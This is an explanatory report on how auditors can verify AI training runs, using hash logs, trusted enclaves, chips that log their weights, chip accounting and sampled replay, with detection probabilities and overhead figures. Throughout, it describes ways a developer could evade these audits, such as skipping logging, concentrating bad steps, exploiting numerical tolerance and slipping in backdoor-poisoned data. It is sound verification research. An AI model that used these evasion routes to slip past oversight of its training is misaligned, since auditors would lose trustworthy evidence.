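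FG-Trac slows training much more on some models than on others. On a small image classifier, it raised the time for one pass over the data from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, or less than 2%. On two models that analyse brain scans, training took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. These figures include estimating how much each example influenced the others, which needs extra gradient calculations. The logs for 100 passes over 60,000 images took up 1.2 gigabytes, or about 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, one pass over a billion documents would produce about 200 gigabytes of logs, which a large developer could easily store. The slowdown at that scale is harder to predict from such small models.

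FG-Trac hashes each person's identifier without adding a secret random number, so an outsider could still guess who took part. A more basic limitation is that Chen and colleagues assume the developer runs the logging code as designed. A developer could switch it off for some batches before publishing the root and leave no trace of those batches.

### A platform that watches the training

A neutral platform could run the training itself and write the record, so that the auditor would not need to trust the developer's log. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and a few settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs an "AI bill of materials", a standard list of everything that went into the model. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature.

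Producing the record took about 0.35 to 0.39 seconds regardless of the run's length. That was about 3% of a 13-second run but less than 0.2% of a run of nearly four minutes. The experiments used a single consumer graphics card and small jobs. Hashing the data and checkpoints of a large language model would take longer, but it would probably still be a small share of a run that lasts months.

Developers can't run their own code on the platform, because custom code could bypass the logging or falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Leading developers constantly write new training code, so they could not use the prototype in its current form. Vandendriessche and colleagues hope that training libraries will eventually produce verifiable evidence themselves.

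The auditor also has to trust the platform's operator and security. An attacker who steals the signing key can forge records, and one who breaks out of the isolated training environment could tamper with the process. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. Even if the operator is honest, the platform cannot detect poisoned examples in a correctly formatted dataset, and its records don't cover training that the developer does elsewhere.

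### Trusted execution environments

Hardware can also provide signed evidence about a training run. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. When a program starts inside one, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets a remote auditor check which program is running.

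The attestation covers the software loaded at launch. It covers the training data only if that software hashes the data and adds the result to a protected log. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe a 2025 system called Atlas that works this way, recording training steps from inside an enclave built into Intel processors.

Until recently, enclaves were found mostly on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes running full-scale training entirely inside an enclave as still often impractical. It proposes keeping the model's state and the checking program in the enclave while a fast but untrusted graphics chip (GPU) does the heavy arithmetic. The enclave checks the GPU by recomputing random samples of its work.

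Newer GPUs have protected modes of their own. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much protection slows training on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. With a 41-billion-parameter model, the time per training step rose from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, and 24% for the first model when it used a less precise 8-bit number format. The extra time came from encrypting the traffic between chips, and the arithmetic ran as fast as before.

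A slowdown of 10–13% is expensive on a large run but probably affordable. However, the experiment used only one machine, and large training runs use many. The protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so data must take a slower route through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training. They expect a new industry standard to allow direct transfers, but the hardware they tested does not support it yet.

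An auditor who relies on an enclave has to trust the chipmaker to design it securely and protect the signing keys. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by observing side effects such as timing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that users must trust the cloud company to guard the machines against physical attack. This is a serious problem if the developer under audit owns the data centre. An enclave's attestations describe only what happens inside it, so they cannot reveal an undeclared training run on another machine.

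### Chips that log the weights they hold

To find undeclared training, an auditor needs evidence from chips whose owner may not want to provide it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record which weights they hold. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the computation, copy the part of the model in the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and hash the copy. The moments would have to be unpredictable, or the owner could load harmless weights just before each one. The hash would stay in memory that only this software can write to, or the chip would sign it and send it to a trusted server.

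An inspector would later ask the developer for a training record that explains each logged hash. If the developer can't provide one, the chip probably took part in an undeclared run. Checking that the record leads to the hashed weights requires replay.

Shavit assumes that a determined owner can eventually defeat any protection on a chip in its own building. Inspectors would therefore physically examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering and check their serial numbers. Suppose a share $q$ of the developer's chips takes part in a forbidden run that lasts a year, and each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average. About 95% of those chips will log at least once in a given month, so an inspection of a random chip finds evidence with probability $0.95q$. To have a 90% chance of finding any evidence in $n$ inspections, the inspector needs

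$$(1 - 0.95q)^n \le 0.1$$

If 1% of the chips take part, $n$ is about 240 over the year. Larger runs need fewer inspections because they use more chips. In Shavit's estimates, a chip-day is the most computation that one Nvidia H100 could do in a day.

| Size of the forbidden run | Chip-days | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
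| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 29,600 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |

The estimates count only weights logged after a run passes the size limit, so they guarantee detection only for runs at least twice that size. Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million more powerful chips worldwide for runs like the one in the third row. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

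Shavit presents this as a high-level design with open problems. The chip would need to identify which part of its memory holds the weights and distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until chips can make that distinction, owners would have to exempt some of them, and a developer could use those for a forbidden run. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and some may be impossible to locate. The auditor also has to trust the chipmaker, which writes and signs the logging software and could collude with the developer.

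### Sealed chips with a second processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device called a flexHEG. It seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" that can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also destroy the chip.

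The guarantee processors could exchange encrypted information and combine it into a statement such as "this model used less than a given amount of computation", without revealing anything else about the run. They could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run when the model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, or by blocking a chip whose owner has not installed a required update.

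Rival states would have to trust the device, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the factories open to scrutiny. They expect strong physical security and reliable checking methods to take several years to develop. Early versions might reuse existing network hardware, protected by locks, seals and cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, however, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one variant in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

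If it worked, a flexHEG could expose an undeclared run on its own chip. It couldn't detect training on chips without one, so Petrie and colleagues also call for monitoring of chip factories and an international register of powerful AI chips. The device also couldn't distinguish a search for security holes by a user who plans to repair them from one by a user who plans to exploit them, because the computation looks the same.

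### Accounting for every chip

To help find undeclared runs, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of looking for secret data centres, since only a few companies can make advanced chips and a developer could spread one run over many buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none leave.

Inspectors would then account for the chips' time. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify jobs that used 290,000, then 10,000 chip-days remain unexplained. By Shavit's figures, that is enough for two runs the size of GPT-3 but not for one the size of PaLM. After three months at that rate, the unexplained time would be enough for PaLM as well. These are cautious estimates because they assume that chips run at their full theoretical speed, which real training never reaches.

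Verifying the declared jobs is the hard part. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably identify training from signs such as electricity use if the developer tried to hide it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but an outside link that is only fast enough to send answers to users, not to exchange gradients with other groups. Taps that record network traffic could provide further evidence.

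Most of these methods need years of research, but inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if given permission. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower protection programmes to work well. An employee who knows about a secret run can report it without any new hardware, so whistleblowing may be the most practical way to find one today.

### Linking the audited model to the one in service

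An auditor can detect a swapped model by comparing the hash of the audited weights with the hash of the weights in service, but only if the second hash is genuine. A developer that supplies the second hash can submit a copy of the first, so an independent person or system has to compute it on the machine that runs the model for users.

An enclave can do this by running a program that hashes the weights as it loads them and does not start if the result differs from the audited hash. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar method, running both evaluation and deployment in enclaves so that each side can check that the model is the same. Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured protected service produces text only about 1–3% more slowly, although badly configured software can lose 30–40% of its speed.

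Matching weights are not enough, because the same model can behave differently with different instructions. Ojewale and colleagues want the record to link each deployment to its prompt templates, safety filters, connected tools and settings for how the model picks words. Comparing hashes may also be too strict for an auditor's purposes. Developers often serve a compressed copy of a model, which stores the weights less precisely, and its hash won't match the original's even if the copy behaves almost identically. The auditor then has to either test the compressed copy or get a trustworthy record of the conversion.

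If a remote service runs in an enclave, a user's software can check the model before sending a prompt. It requests an attestation, confirms that the signature leads back to the chipmaker, and compares the program's hash with the one the auditor approved. It then sends the prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. This shows that the audited model is answering, but not that the audit was thorough.

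Without an enclave, a user can check much less. In one method, customers who pay for fine-tuning plant a few examples with a secret trigger in their data, then test whether the finished model responds to it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) that the test catches only a provider that skips the fine-tuning altogether.

AFTune is a proposed system for customers who never see the weights. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and sends the customer hashes of intermediate results during the run. Afterwards, the customer picks parts of the run at random, and an enclave on the provider's side replays them and returns only the verdict. The same method can check individual answers from the finished model. On language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording the hashes and intermediate results made fine-tuning 11–36% slower. The provider also had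 to store 131–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

The customer's chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how much of the run the provider changed. With the 8-billion-parameter model, checking 5% of the run would give the customer a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider instead altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking half the run would give only a 50–75% chance of catching the change, depending on how finely the record divides the model.

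## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

To check whether a training record was true when the developer wrote it, an auditor can replay recorded training steps and compare the results with the record. Replaying a whole run would be the most thorough check, but it takes as much computation as training. Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to replay only a sample.

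### The protocol step by step

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, describe a recent version for a client who pays a developer to fine-tune a model. It works like this:

1. **Commit.** Before training starts, the two sides fix the hashes of the starting weights and settings, the Merkle root of the dataset, and the rule for choosing which steps to check.
2. **Train and record.** At every step, the training program hashes the state before and after the update, the batch, and figures such as the loss. It chains each entry to the one before. Every few steps it also saves a complete checkpoint.
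3. **Seal.** After the last step, the developer sends the auditor the final hash of the chain, a Merkle root over all the entries and the hash of the finished weights.
4. **Sample.** A random number that did not exist before the seal determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. **Replay.** For each of these steps, the developer hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint and the batches used since then. The auditor checks them against the sealed hashes, restores the checkpoint and repeats the training up to the chosen step.
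6. **Compare.** If the result differs from the record, or the developer can't produce the files, the auditor rejects the run.

Suppose the record lists a weight of 0.5, an optimizer state of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, as in the earlier example, and the declared batch produces a gradient of 2. The new weight must then be 0.48. If the record lists 0.49, the developer used a different batch, different settings or a different program.

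Replay can also expose the undeclared batch between steps 500 and 501 that a hash chain would miss. The weights recorded after step 501 contain two updates, so a replay with the one declared batch will not reproduce them. The developer could try to hide this by recording a different starting state for step 501, so the auditor must also check that each step starts exactly where the previous one ended and that the last state is the delivered model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SciCheck* that their protocol omits this check, so a developer could record one run and submit the model from another. Comparing the committed hashes would detect this.

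### Why the sampling comes after the seal

The training record has to be sealed after training and before the steps to be checked are drawn. A developer who knew in advance which steps the auditor would check could do those honestly and cheat on the rest, and one who could still edit the record after the draw could repair the chosen steps before handing them over.

The random number also has to come from a source that neither side controls. In Xia and colleagues' design, it comes from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, and is hashed together with the end of the sealed chain. This works only if the developer can't prepare several sealed records and submit the one with the most favorable draw. Their prototype is simpler and generates the number locally after sealing. The protocol in *OVIG* (2026) also draws its sample after the developer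 has committed its evidence, but a committee replays the chosen intervals and votes, so the result doesn't depend on one auditor.

Auditing during training is riskier. Jin and colleagues, whose AFTune system replays parts of a run inside an enclave, warn that a provider could learn from early checks how often and where the customer tends to check. SciCheck checks a fixed number of segments, and the developer could learn after each epoch (one pass over the training data) which segments were drawn. Once the last draw has appeared, the developer can fabricate the rest of the run without risk of being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same probability every time, so that the developer learns nothing about future draws from past ones.

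### From partial verification to proof-of-learning

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, describes the basic idea as a way to detect poisoned training data, which an attacker adds to manipulate a model. The developer puts the settings, the hashes of the data and a series of checkpoints into one hash tree and signs the root. The auditor then picks some segments between checkpoints and re-runs them. Berghoff stresses that the method shows only which data went into the model, so poisoned data that the developer declares would pass.

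Berghoff also found a weakness in checking only some of the segments. The number of steps the developer declares for a segment is unverified until somebody replays it. A developer could declare an ordinary segment that in fact included many extra steps on undeclared data. The auditor could look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far, but the developer could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change across several segments.

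A year later, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, used a similar procedure for a different purpose, which was to let a model's owner prove that they had trained it, for example after someone stole it. The owner keeps a checkpoint every $k$ steps, a list of the examples used in between, and signatures of the data. For each epoch, the auditor replays the segments in which the weights changed most. Honest updates tend to be small, and Jia and colleagues expected large updates to show most clearly the errors in a forgery made with little computation.

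They replayed segments instead of the whole run because small differences in how chips do arithmetic build up over time. They measured this on an image classifier trained for 78,000 steps. After one replayed step, the weights were off by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the entire run with the same data order and starting weights, the weights were off by about 96% of that distance.

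Even over short segments, the auditor had to accept results that were close but not identical. Later researchers showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to forge records that passed early versions of the check. Xia and colleagues cite this work as a reason to require exact matches.

Proof-of-learning also covers the start of a run. If the developer claims to have begun with random weights, a statistical test checks whether they look random. The classifier's weights failed this test after an average of only seven training steps. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own valid record, and so on back to a random start.

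Replay reveals some of the training data to the auditor, and the share revealed grows with the number of epochs. If the auditor replays a random tenth of each epoch, the chance of seeing any given example at least once in $E$ epochs is $1 - 0.9^E$. That chance is practically 100% for the classifier, which trained for 200 epochs, but 10% for a single epoch, which is closer to how developers train large language models on most of their text.

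### Tying the run to one dataset

In 2023, Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, proof-of-training-data. It has to stop even a developer who will use more computation than the original training took to hide a forbidden dataset, whereas proof-of-learning only has to stop forgers who use less.

Their first tool takes away the developer's freedom to choose convenient starting weights or a convenient data order. The developer has to derive the random seed from the dataset itself:

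$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \,\|\, H(d_2) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, H(d_a) \,\|\, r\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples, $\|$ means joining the hashes end to end, and $r$ is a number the developer picks so that it can run the same data more than once. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter in one document produces a different seed and an unrelated order. A developer who trained on one dataset therefore can't declare a slightly edited version, because the checkpoints would not match the new order.

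To see whether the checkpoints fit, the auditor uses the fact that a model remembers recent training text a little better than other text. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of an example $d$ by weights $W$ as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

Memorisation of a training passage is the model's loss on held-out text minus its loss on that passage, so losses of 3.2 and 3.0 give a memorisation of 0.2. In one experiment, researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of the passages used between two checkpoints was highest at the second checkpoint and then faded. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had one billion parameters, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning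 rate is low.

The auditor can use the same test to estimate the maximum share of declared data that the developer skipped. For each passage, the auditor measures how much memorisation rose during the segment, then finds the level that only 10% of held-out passages fall below. Skipped passages should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If 4% of all declared passages fall below it, the developer skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the declared passages. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate distinguished honest segments from ones in which the researchers had skipped 5% of the data.

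These tests only require running the model, not training it, so they take little computation. On a 1% sample of the data, they use about 1.3% as much as the original training. The auditor can then replay only the segments that look suspicious.

Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because the auditor doesn't have the passages to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared computer code to one of the 18 segments, the memorisation test showed nothing unusual. But the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments, and replaying the segment confirmed that something was wrong. A modest amount of data added to a few segments would still go undetected, so the tests can't detect backdoors or copyright violations. The seed method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training, so there is no finished dataset to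 hash beforehand. This is a large gap, since developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train models to reason and use tools.

### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose a record contains $N$ steps, $k$ of them are bad, and the auditor checks $s$ steps at random. A step is bad if its recorded result does not follow from its recorded starting point and batch. The auditor misses the fraud only if all $s$ checks land on the $N-k$ good steps, so the chance of catching it is

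$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Xia and colleagues calculate an auditor's chance of catching bad steps with 10 checks in a run of 200 steps. The chance of catching at least one is 5.0% if the run has one bad step, 22.8% if it has five and 40.9% if it has ten.

In a long run, the share of steps that the auditor checks matters more than the length of the run. If the auditor checks 1% of the steps, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ bad steps is close to $1 - 0.99^k$. That is about 95% for 300 bad steps and 1% for a single bad step. This is the rule of three again, with checked steps in place of trials.

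Steps that follow a bad step will still pass if the developer computes them honestly from the altered weights, so the auditor has to replay the bad step itself. This can happen even if the auditor didn't choose that step, because each replay starts from a checkpoint and runs through the steps leading up to the chosen one. In one of Xia and colleagues' setups, with a checkpoint every five steps, ten random checks had a 23% chance of picking one of five skipped updates, but a 55% chance of replaying at least one on the way to a chosen step.

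Random checks work well against a developer who skips training to save money. If a tenth of the run is missing, checking 29 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of catching it, whether the run has a thousand segments or a million. But planting a backdoor may take far fewer steps. Jin and colleagues describe an attack that used 1,401 poisoned examples. In their small fine-tuning runs, these would fill at least 22 groups of four steps, and replaying a tenth of the groups would catch the attack 90% of the time. In the GPT-2 experiment, however, a batch held about 480 passages, so all 1,401 examples would fit in three steps. An auditor who checked 1% of the steps would have only a 3% chance of finding them.

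Berghoff points out that so few poisoned examples might have little effect. Later training could also weaken a backdoor, so auditors have reason to replay the last part of a run in full.

### Choosing steps that look suspicious

An auditor might do better by concentrating on steps that look odd in the record. Xia and colleagues tested this with ReplayAudit, which scores each step by its change in loss and the size of its update. It measures how far each value is from the run's median, in units of the typical spread, and adds the two distances. About 80% of the checks go to the 15% of steps with the highest scores, or fewer checks if that group runs out of steps. The system picks the rest at random from the steps it has not yet chosen.

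To see whether this saves time, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, once honestly and three times with some form of cheating. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many steps an auditor would have to select for a 90% chance of including a bad one. They then timed complete audits of the honest run, checking that many steps each time.

| Cheating | Checks needed at random | Checks needed with scores | Median audit time at random | Median audit time with scores | Change |
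|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

The scores helped the auditor find steps with a raised learning rate, which often scored high, but not skipped updates. The top 15% of steps included two of the five with a raised learning rate in one case and five of the ten in the other. It included no skipped updates, so the auditor's 15 checks in that group found none, and another 31 checks were needed among the other steps. Results were similar in longer runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Across three runs for each kind of cheating, the top 15% contained 9 of 15 steps with a raised learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

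These savings may be hard to achieve in practice. The researchers knew which steps were bad when they set the number of checks, and a real auditor would not. The developer also writes the figures that determine the scores. Xia and colleagues calculated that if a developer reported normal-looking figures for five bad steps in a 200-step run, the auditor would need 92 checks with the scores and 74 without them. Replay would expose the false figures, but only at the steps it covered. I expect scores to be more useful for finding mistakes and careless cheating than for catching a developer who has studied the system.

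The researchers also tried a full audit on a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for 100 steps. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The audit checked ten randomly selected steps, including 35 and 51 but not 19. The first seven passed. At step 35, the recorded update size was 0, but the replay produced about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run and stopped. By then the audit had replayed 34 steps, counting repeats, and taken about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. Replay also exposed the other two frauds when the researchers checked steps 19 and 51 separately.

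ReplayAudit requires replayed results to match the record exactly, whereas earlier systems could be forged because they tolerated some mismatch. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit. The auditor needed the same type of chip and software as the developer. The settings that made exact matches possible slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter models by 13–50%, and hashing and saving the record added less than 1%.

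All of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The runs were also at most a few hundred steps long, so they provide little evidence about the cost of auditing the original training of a large model.

### When the developer invents part of the run

SciCheck combines replay with a statistical test of the whole record. It is meant for scientists who want colleagues to verify a trained model. The auditor first trains a reference model with the declared settings, then compares statistics of its gradients with those in the submitted record. The auditor also replays ten 50-step segments, using checkpoints that the developer committed to in a Merkle tree after each epoch.

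Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 1,620 training runs of three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some runs were honest. In others, the developer reversed the sign of some gradients, corrupted some of the data, or stopped training early and invented the rest of the record. The system's F1 scores on the three kinds of network were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976. F1 equals 1 when there are no missed cheats or false accusations, and is lower otherwise. The system rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of one kind of network and none of the honest runs of the other two.

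Nearly all the detections came from replay. It caught every run with altered gradients or corrupted data, because the cheating affected every segment. The gradient statistics caught strong cases of sign reversal but were nearly useless against invented records, which reused statistics from the genuine part of the run. Given a random invented run and a random honest one, the detectors scored the invented one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

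When a tenth of the run was invented, 31–47% of the cheats passed. This is roughly the expected rate, because ten random segments all miss the invented part about 35% of the time. When half the run was invented, none passed. In nearly all the misses that the researchers traced for one kind of network, the random sample had included no invented segments. In one case, the sample included a partly invented segment, but the tolerance was loose enough for it to pass.

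Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor had to train the reference model. Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The auditor also uses the reference run to set the tolerance, but the results suggest that a system designed to use less computation could drop the statistical test and lose little accuracy against these particular attacks. Nguyen and colleagues did not test records forged specifically to pass replay.

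### Dividing the model as well as the run

A replay normally needs the whole model in memory. AFTune has to work inside an enclave, which may be too small for that, so it divides the run into blocks by layer and by training step. One block might cover four of the model's layers over eight steps. The provider stores the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers, along with the weights and optimizer state at the start and end of each group of steps. With these, the enclave can replay one block without the rest of the run. The output of each block must match the input of the next, so that the separately checked blocks form one continuous run.

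Jin and colleagues' results show that a customer can catch some tampering more often by choosing which blocks to check than by checking more blocks at random. Suppose the provider replaces a tenth of the training examples with malicious ones. Only the blocks that contain the first layers receive the data directly. Later layers correctly process whatever reaches them, so their blocks pass the check. With an 8-billion-parameter model, checking 20% of all blocks at random would catch the replacement only 36% of the time. Checking 10% of all blocks, all of them at the input, would catch it 98% of the time, because only one block in eight is at the input and the customer would be checking most of those.

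The replays are slow because the enclave runs on an ordinary processor. Training that model on 2,048 examples took 63 seconds without AFTune, and verifying a single block took 48 seconds. Checking 5% of the blocks one after another would take over five minutes, although several enclaves could share the work. AFTune also still depends on a tolerance for small numerical differences. In tests of the model's answers, the researchers found that with a common 16-bit number format, harmful changes could pass as rounding errors. They recommend at least 32-bit numbers for those checks.

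### How much a developer would have to store

For a full training run, storage may be a bigger obstacle than hashing. A run of $T$ steps with a checkpoint every $g$ steps needs $T/g$ checkpoints. In 2020, Berghoff estimated that each checkpoint of a large network, which then meant one with about 130 million parameters, would take up about 2 gigabytes.

Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a checkpoint stores three numbers per parameter. At 4 bytes per number, a model with a trillion parameters needs 12 terabytes per checkpoint. The table shows the total checkpoint storage for a run of 100,000 steps, and the chance of catching 300 bad steps in a row if the auditor replays 1% of the run in randomly chosen segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next.

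| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Chance of catching 300 bad steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 petabytes | 1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 12 petabytes | 3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 120 petabytes | 26% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1,200 petabytes | 95% |

The first row is affordable, since 1.2 petabytes fit on 40 hard disks of 30 terabytes each. But all 300 bad steps can then lie in one segment, and the auditor replays only one segment in 100. Jin and colleagues likewise note that a provider cheating under AFTune does best by concentrating its changes in as few blocks as possible. The 95% figure for 300 bad steps holds only if the auditor can choose steps individually or the bad steps are spread over many segments.

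A developer can save space by deleting checkpoints during the run, as SciCheck does. The developer commits to the checkpoints from one stretch of training, learns which segments the auditor wants, and deletes the checkpoints for the rest. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, this cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. For the trillion-parameter model, a developer could save a checkpoint every 10 steps and delete the unselected ones every 1,000 steps. This would take about 1.2 petabytes for the current stretch, plus up to 1.6 petabytes for the selected segments if the developer kept them all until the end. Keeping every checkpoint would take 120 petabytes.

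The developer could instead record a hash of the state after every step but save the full state only every 1,000 steps. The hashes for the whole run would take up 3.2 megabytes. When the auditor chose a step, the developer would regenerate its starting state from the last checkpoint before it. This makes individual steps checkable with little storage but requires more computation. If the auditor chose 1,000 steps at random, about ten would fall between each pair of checkpoints, and the developer would have to repeat roughly nine tenths of the run to reach them all. The regenerated weights would also have to match the originals bit for bit, because any difference would change the hash.

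## Making training repeatable to the last bit

An auditor who replays a training step with the declared data, code and seed may still get slightly different weights from the developer's, so an honest developer could fail the audit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with identical software, seeds and deterministic settings. The weights still drifted further apart as training went on.

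### Why two honest runs differ

Most of the arithmetic in training uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The chip rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it gets 1.004, rounds this to 1.00, adds the second 0.004 and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, but the order of additions can still change the last ones.

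A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines their partial sums. Chips with different numbers of cores split the work differently. Even on a single chip, the order of the additions can vary from run to run, because some threads wait longer than others for data from memory.

The size of a batch can also change the order in which numbers are added. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes work by Thinking Machines Lab on why a language model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always picks the most probable next word. The server processes each prompt in a batch with other requests that have arrived, and its software splits the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The lab wrote routines that keep the same order at every batch size, and 1,000 repeated runs then gave identical outputs. According to Hatta, the routines reduced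 throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later cut the loss to about 34%. These figures are for answering prompts, but the same problem arises in training when a developer spreads a batch over a different number of chips. The second team also helped to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible, which is harder than for ordinary training because one changed word in the model's generated text can alter everything that follows.

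*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes that had to be removed to train a model whose training anyone can replay. Many chips can calculate $a \times b + c$ with a single "fused" instruction that rounds once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. With rounding to three significant digits, the fused instruction calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 as 1.5129 − 1.51, which is 0.0029. With separate steps, the product is first rounded to 1.51, so the answer is 0. The compiler, which translates the program for a particular chip, decides which version to use.

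Division can also give different results on different chips. An ordinary processor divides directly, but Nvidia's software may multiply by a rounded reciprocal instead. With three digits of precision, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. Apple's GPUs also replace numbers extremely close to zero (below about $10^{-38}$ in the 32-bit format) with zero, while ordinary processors and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.

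Finally, the same random seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator. On an Nvidia GPU, the numbers also depend on how the program divides its work among threads. The remedy is a generator that calculates the random number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so the number is the same whichever thread computes it.

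### Determinism on identical hardware

A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine and software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but this mode does not make an Nvidia GPU give the same bits as an Apple one. An auditor who can use the same type of chip and software as the developer only needs determinism.

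*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) measured the overhead of determinism when training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Xia and colleagues measured it for LoRA fine-tuning of a model of similar size.

| Tokens per passage | Slowdown, full training | Slowdown, LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | not measured | 13.2% |
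| 1,024 | not measured | 25.3% |
| 2,048 | 1.6% | 49.5% |
| 4,096 | 3.9% | not measured |
| 8,192 | 8.2% | not measured |

In Xia and colleagues' longer runs, which used 512 tokens, the slowdown was 9–11%.

Making training repeatable slows it more as passages get longer, mainly because of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Attention makes up a larger share of the work in longer passages, and calculating its gradients in a fixed order is slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 23–82% for that calculation alone.

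The two teams' results differ by a factor of about 30 at 2,048 tokens, the only length both tested. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose a deterministic version of each operation individually instead of using PyTorch's general deterministic setting. This probably explains much of the gap, but the type of training and the hardware also differed. Developers may not get the lower figures just by switching on a deterministic mode.

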